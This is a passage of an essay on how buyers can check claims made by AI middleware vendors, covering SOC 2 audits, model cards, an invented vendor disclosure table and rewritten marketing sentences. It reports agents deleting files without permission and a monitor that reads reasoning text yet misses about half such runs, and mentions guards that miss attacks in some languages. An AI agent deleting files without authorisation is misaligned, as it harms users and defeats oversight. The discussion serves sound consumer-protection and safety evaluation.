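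A Type 1 report assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. For a middleware company, an auditor might check who can read customers' prompts, whether a second engineer approves each software change, and how quickly the company removes a former employee's access.

These checks are useful to a lamp shop that sends customers' messages through the layer. But a clean security report doesn't show whether the layer detects false answers or whether the named model wrote the answers. The auditor also usually examines only a sample. If a company made 1,000 software changes and the auditor found the required approval for all 25 in a random sample, up to about 11% of the changes could still have lacked approval, at 95% confidence.

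A buyer should therefore read the report rather than rely on a badge on the vendor's website. The important details are which product and period the report covers, which criteria the company chose, what exceptions the auditor found, and whether the report leaves out suppliers such as the company that hosts the model. The buyer can also contact the accounting firm to confirm that it issued the report.

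In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, the gateway that masks personal data. Delve, the vendor LiteLLM had used for compliance, also faced allegations. The allegations are not findings, and the compromise doesn't confirm them, because a company with an accurate audit report can still be compromised. Even if the allegations were true, they wouldn't show that weak controls at LiteLLM had let the attackers in. To establish that, an investigator would have to trace how the attackers got access and identify a control that should have stopped them.

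A customer affected by a compromise needs to know which version they were running, what it could read and which passwords to replace. The certificate doesn't contain this information. Attestation could help establish the version by identifying the running program.

Certificates don't replace evidence for advertising claims. The FTC's 1984 statement says that approval from an industry's self-regulation group won't automatically protect a company from prosecution. A vendor who used an accounting firm's SOC 2 report to support a claim about hallucinations would have an even weaker case, because the report doesn't address that claim.

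### A description that a customer can check

Good templates exist for describing AI products. In 2019, researchers at Google proposed model cards, short documents that give a model's intended uses and its test results for different groups of people and conditions. System cards, like Anthropic's for Fable 5, cover a provider's product as a whole. Both often leave out a third party's layer, because the model's developer doesn't know about it and the application's developer may mention it only as a feature.

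The vendor of such a layer could publish a similar description. In this invented example, a company sells the lamp shop a layer that compares answers with the shop's policies:

| Item | What the vendor writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | The layer flags most answers that the shop's policy documents don't support. |
| Object of the claim | The checking layer. The claim doesn't cover the upstream model or the assistant as a whole. |
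| Evidence | In a test on 2,000 answers, it flagged 82 of 100 unsupported answers and 133 of 1,900 supported ones. |
| Test population and date | English questions from customers about returns, collected in March 2026 and not used to build the layer. One model, named with its version, wrote all the answers. |
| Who checked | Two of our employees labelled the answers without seeing the layer's verdicts. Nobody outside the company has repeated the test. |
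| Known failures | It can't detect errors in the documents. It often misses answers that combine two policies. We haven't tested other languages. |
| What it changes | It replaces flagged answers with a stock sentence. It doesn't change requests. |
| What it stores | Questions and answers for 30 days. Our support staff can read them. |
| Notice to the user | A line on the screen says that the original answer has been replaced. The developer also receives a marker in the response. |

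The object comes early because so many misleading claims, like Workado's, use evidence about one part of the system to describe another. The evidence row gives counts so that customers can work out the error rates and their uncertainty. The layer caught 82% of unsupported answers in the test, but with only 100 such answers, the true rate could plausibly be from 73% to 88%. Of the 1,785 answers that passed, 18 were unsupported, or about 1%.

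The date matters because the shop may later switch to a model that makes fewer but subtler mistakes, and the layer may catch a smaller share of them. The vendor should repeat the test after any such change, or at least state that the old result came from a different model.

"Who checked" should also cover who paid for the test and who controlled it. An outside laboratory that chose its own questions and could publish a bad result provides much better evidence than one that ran the vendor's questions and needed permission to publish. The vendor's employees can also run a good test, provided readers know they work for the vendor.

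Few customers will read nine rows, so the most important limits belong next to the claim. The vendor can link to the full description and keep earlier versions available, so that customers can check what it promised when they bought the product.

### Three marketing sentences, rewritten

Suppose that the same vendor also sells a second layer for agents. Its marketing department proposes three sentences, and the evidence supports only much narrower ones:

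| Proposed sentence | Supportable sentence |
|---|---|
| "Eliminates hallucinations." | "In our March 2026 test on returns questions, the layer flagged 82 of 100 answers that the shop's documents didn't support. It also flagged 133 of 1,900 supported answers." |
| "Sees what the model is thinking." | "The layer reads the reasoning text that the model's provider returns and flags signs that an agent may delete files without permission. In our June 2026 test, agents did so in 18 of 60 flagged runs and 17 of 340 others. The layer has no access to the model's internal state." |
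| "Independently verified." | "An accounting firm examined our security controls from January to June 2026. It didn't test the accuracy of our products. We tested that ourselves, and our method and results are on this page." |

"Eliminates" means that no hallucinations remain, which a finite test can't establish. Even if the layer had caught all 100 unsupported answers, it could still miss up to about 3% of them in use. The rewritten sentence also replaces "hallucinations" with what the layer tests for, which is whether the shop's documents support an answer, not whether the answer is true.

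The second sentence needed a different object because the layer receives only text. The new version describes behaviour that a customer can check. Unauthorized deletions occurred in 30% of flagged runs and 5% of the others, so the flag is informative. But readers can also work out from the figures that the layer missed 17 of the 35 runs with deletions. A company that needs to prevent such deletions altogether should require permission before the harness runs the command.

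"Independently verified" was the closest of the three to being true, because an independent firm had examined something. But most readers would assume the firm had examined the product's main promise, so the sentence misrepresented the type of evidence, which is unlawful in itself according to the FTC's notice. The new version separates what the accountants checked from what the vendor checked. The vendor should also name the firm and let serious buyers read the report.

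The new sentences are longer and less exciting, and a competitor may well keep advertising that it "eliminates hallucinations". Honest vendors lose sales to careless ones this way, which is one reason for legal enforcement. Still, a buyer who has to justify the purchase to someone else may find the numbers persuasive.

### Cost, trade secrets and help to attackers

Such tests are a lot of work for a small company. In the invented example, checking 2,000 answers at three minutes each would take 100 hours, or 200 if two people labelled each one, though a two-person company would spend longer than that building most products. FTC policy considers both the cost of evidence and the harm that a false claim could do. A company can also make a narrower claim, such as "Compares answers with your documents and flags possible differences", which needs only evidence that the layer does this. It can state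 without further testing that nobody has measured the layer's error rates. Workado could have avoided much of its trouble by reading the results that the students had already published.

Trade secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold some details than others. A competitor could copy a carefully written system prompt, but gains little from knowing that a layer adds one. Error rates, storage periods and the name of the fallback model rarely reveal how a product works. The AI Act takes a similar approach. It requires model providers to document their models' abilities and limits for companies that build on those models, while protecting trade secrets.

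A vendor that gets good results by routing each question to the cheapest adequate model may not want to publish its routing rules or even name the models. It can still tell customers that the model varies, record which model answered each request, and let an outside tester measure the results under a confidentiality agreement. If it won't do any of these things, it shouldn't make claims about which model its customers are using.

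The risk of helping attackers is more serious, because a list of "known failures" could show them how to get past a guard. The vendor can report that the guard misses more requests in some languages or in long conversations, and keep the exact wording of working attacks private until it has fixed the problem. Even a broad category can help an attacker, so the vendor may be justified in withholding that too if the guard blocks help with biological weapons. The vendor should then state in the public description that it has withheld some failures for security reasons, and let qualified outside testers see them.

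Most of the description gives an attacker little help. Knowing that a test took place in March, that employees ran it or that the layer stores messages for 30 days doesn't make the guard easier to get past. A notice that the guard has intervened helps an attacker probe it, but Anthropic decided after the Fable 5 dispute that users should see such interventions. An operator who still needs secrecy for a particular safeguard should at least disclose the policy prominently, limit the secrecy to a narrow purpose and give evaluators a way to find out when the safeguard affected their results.
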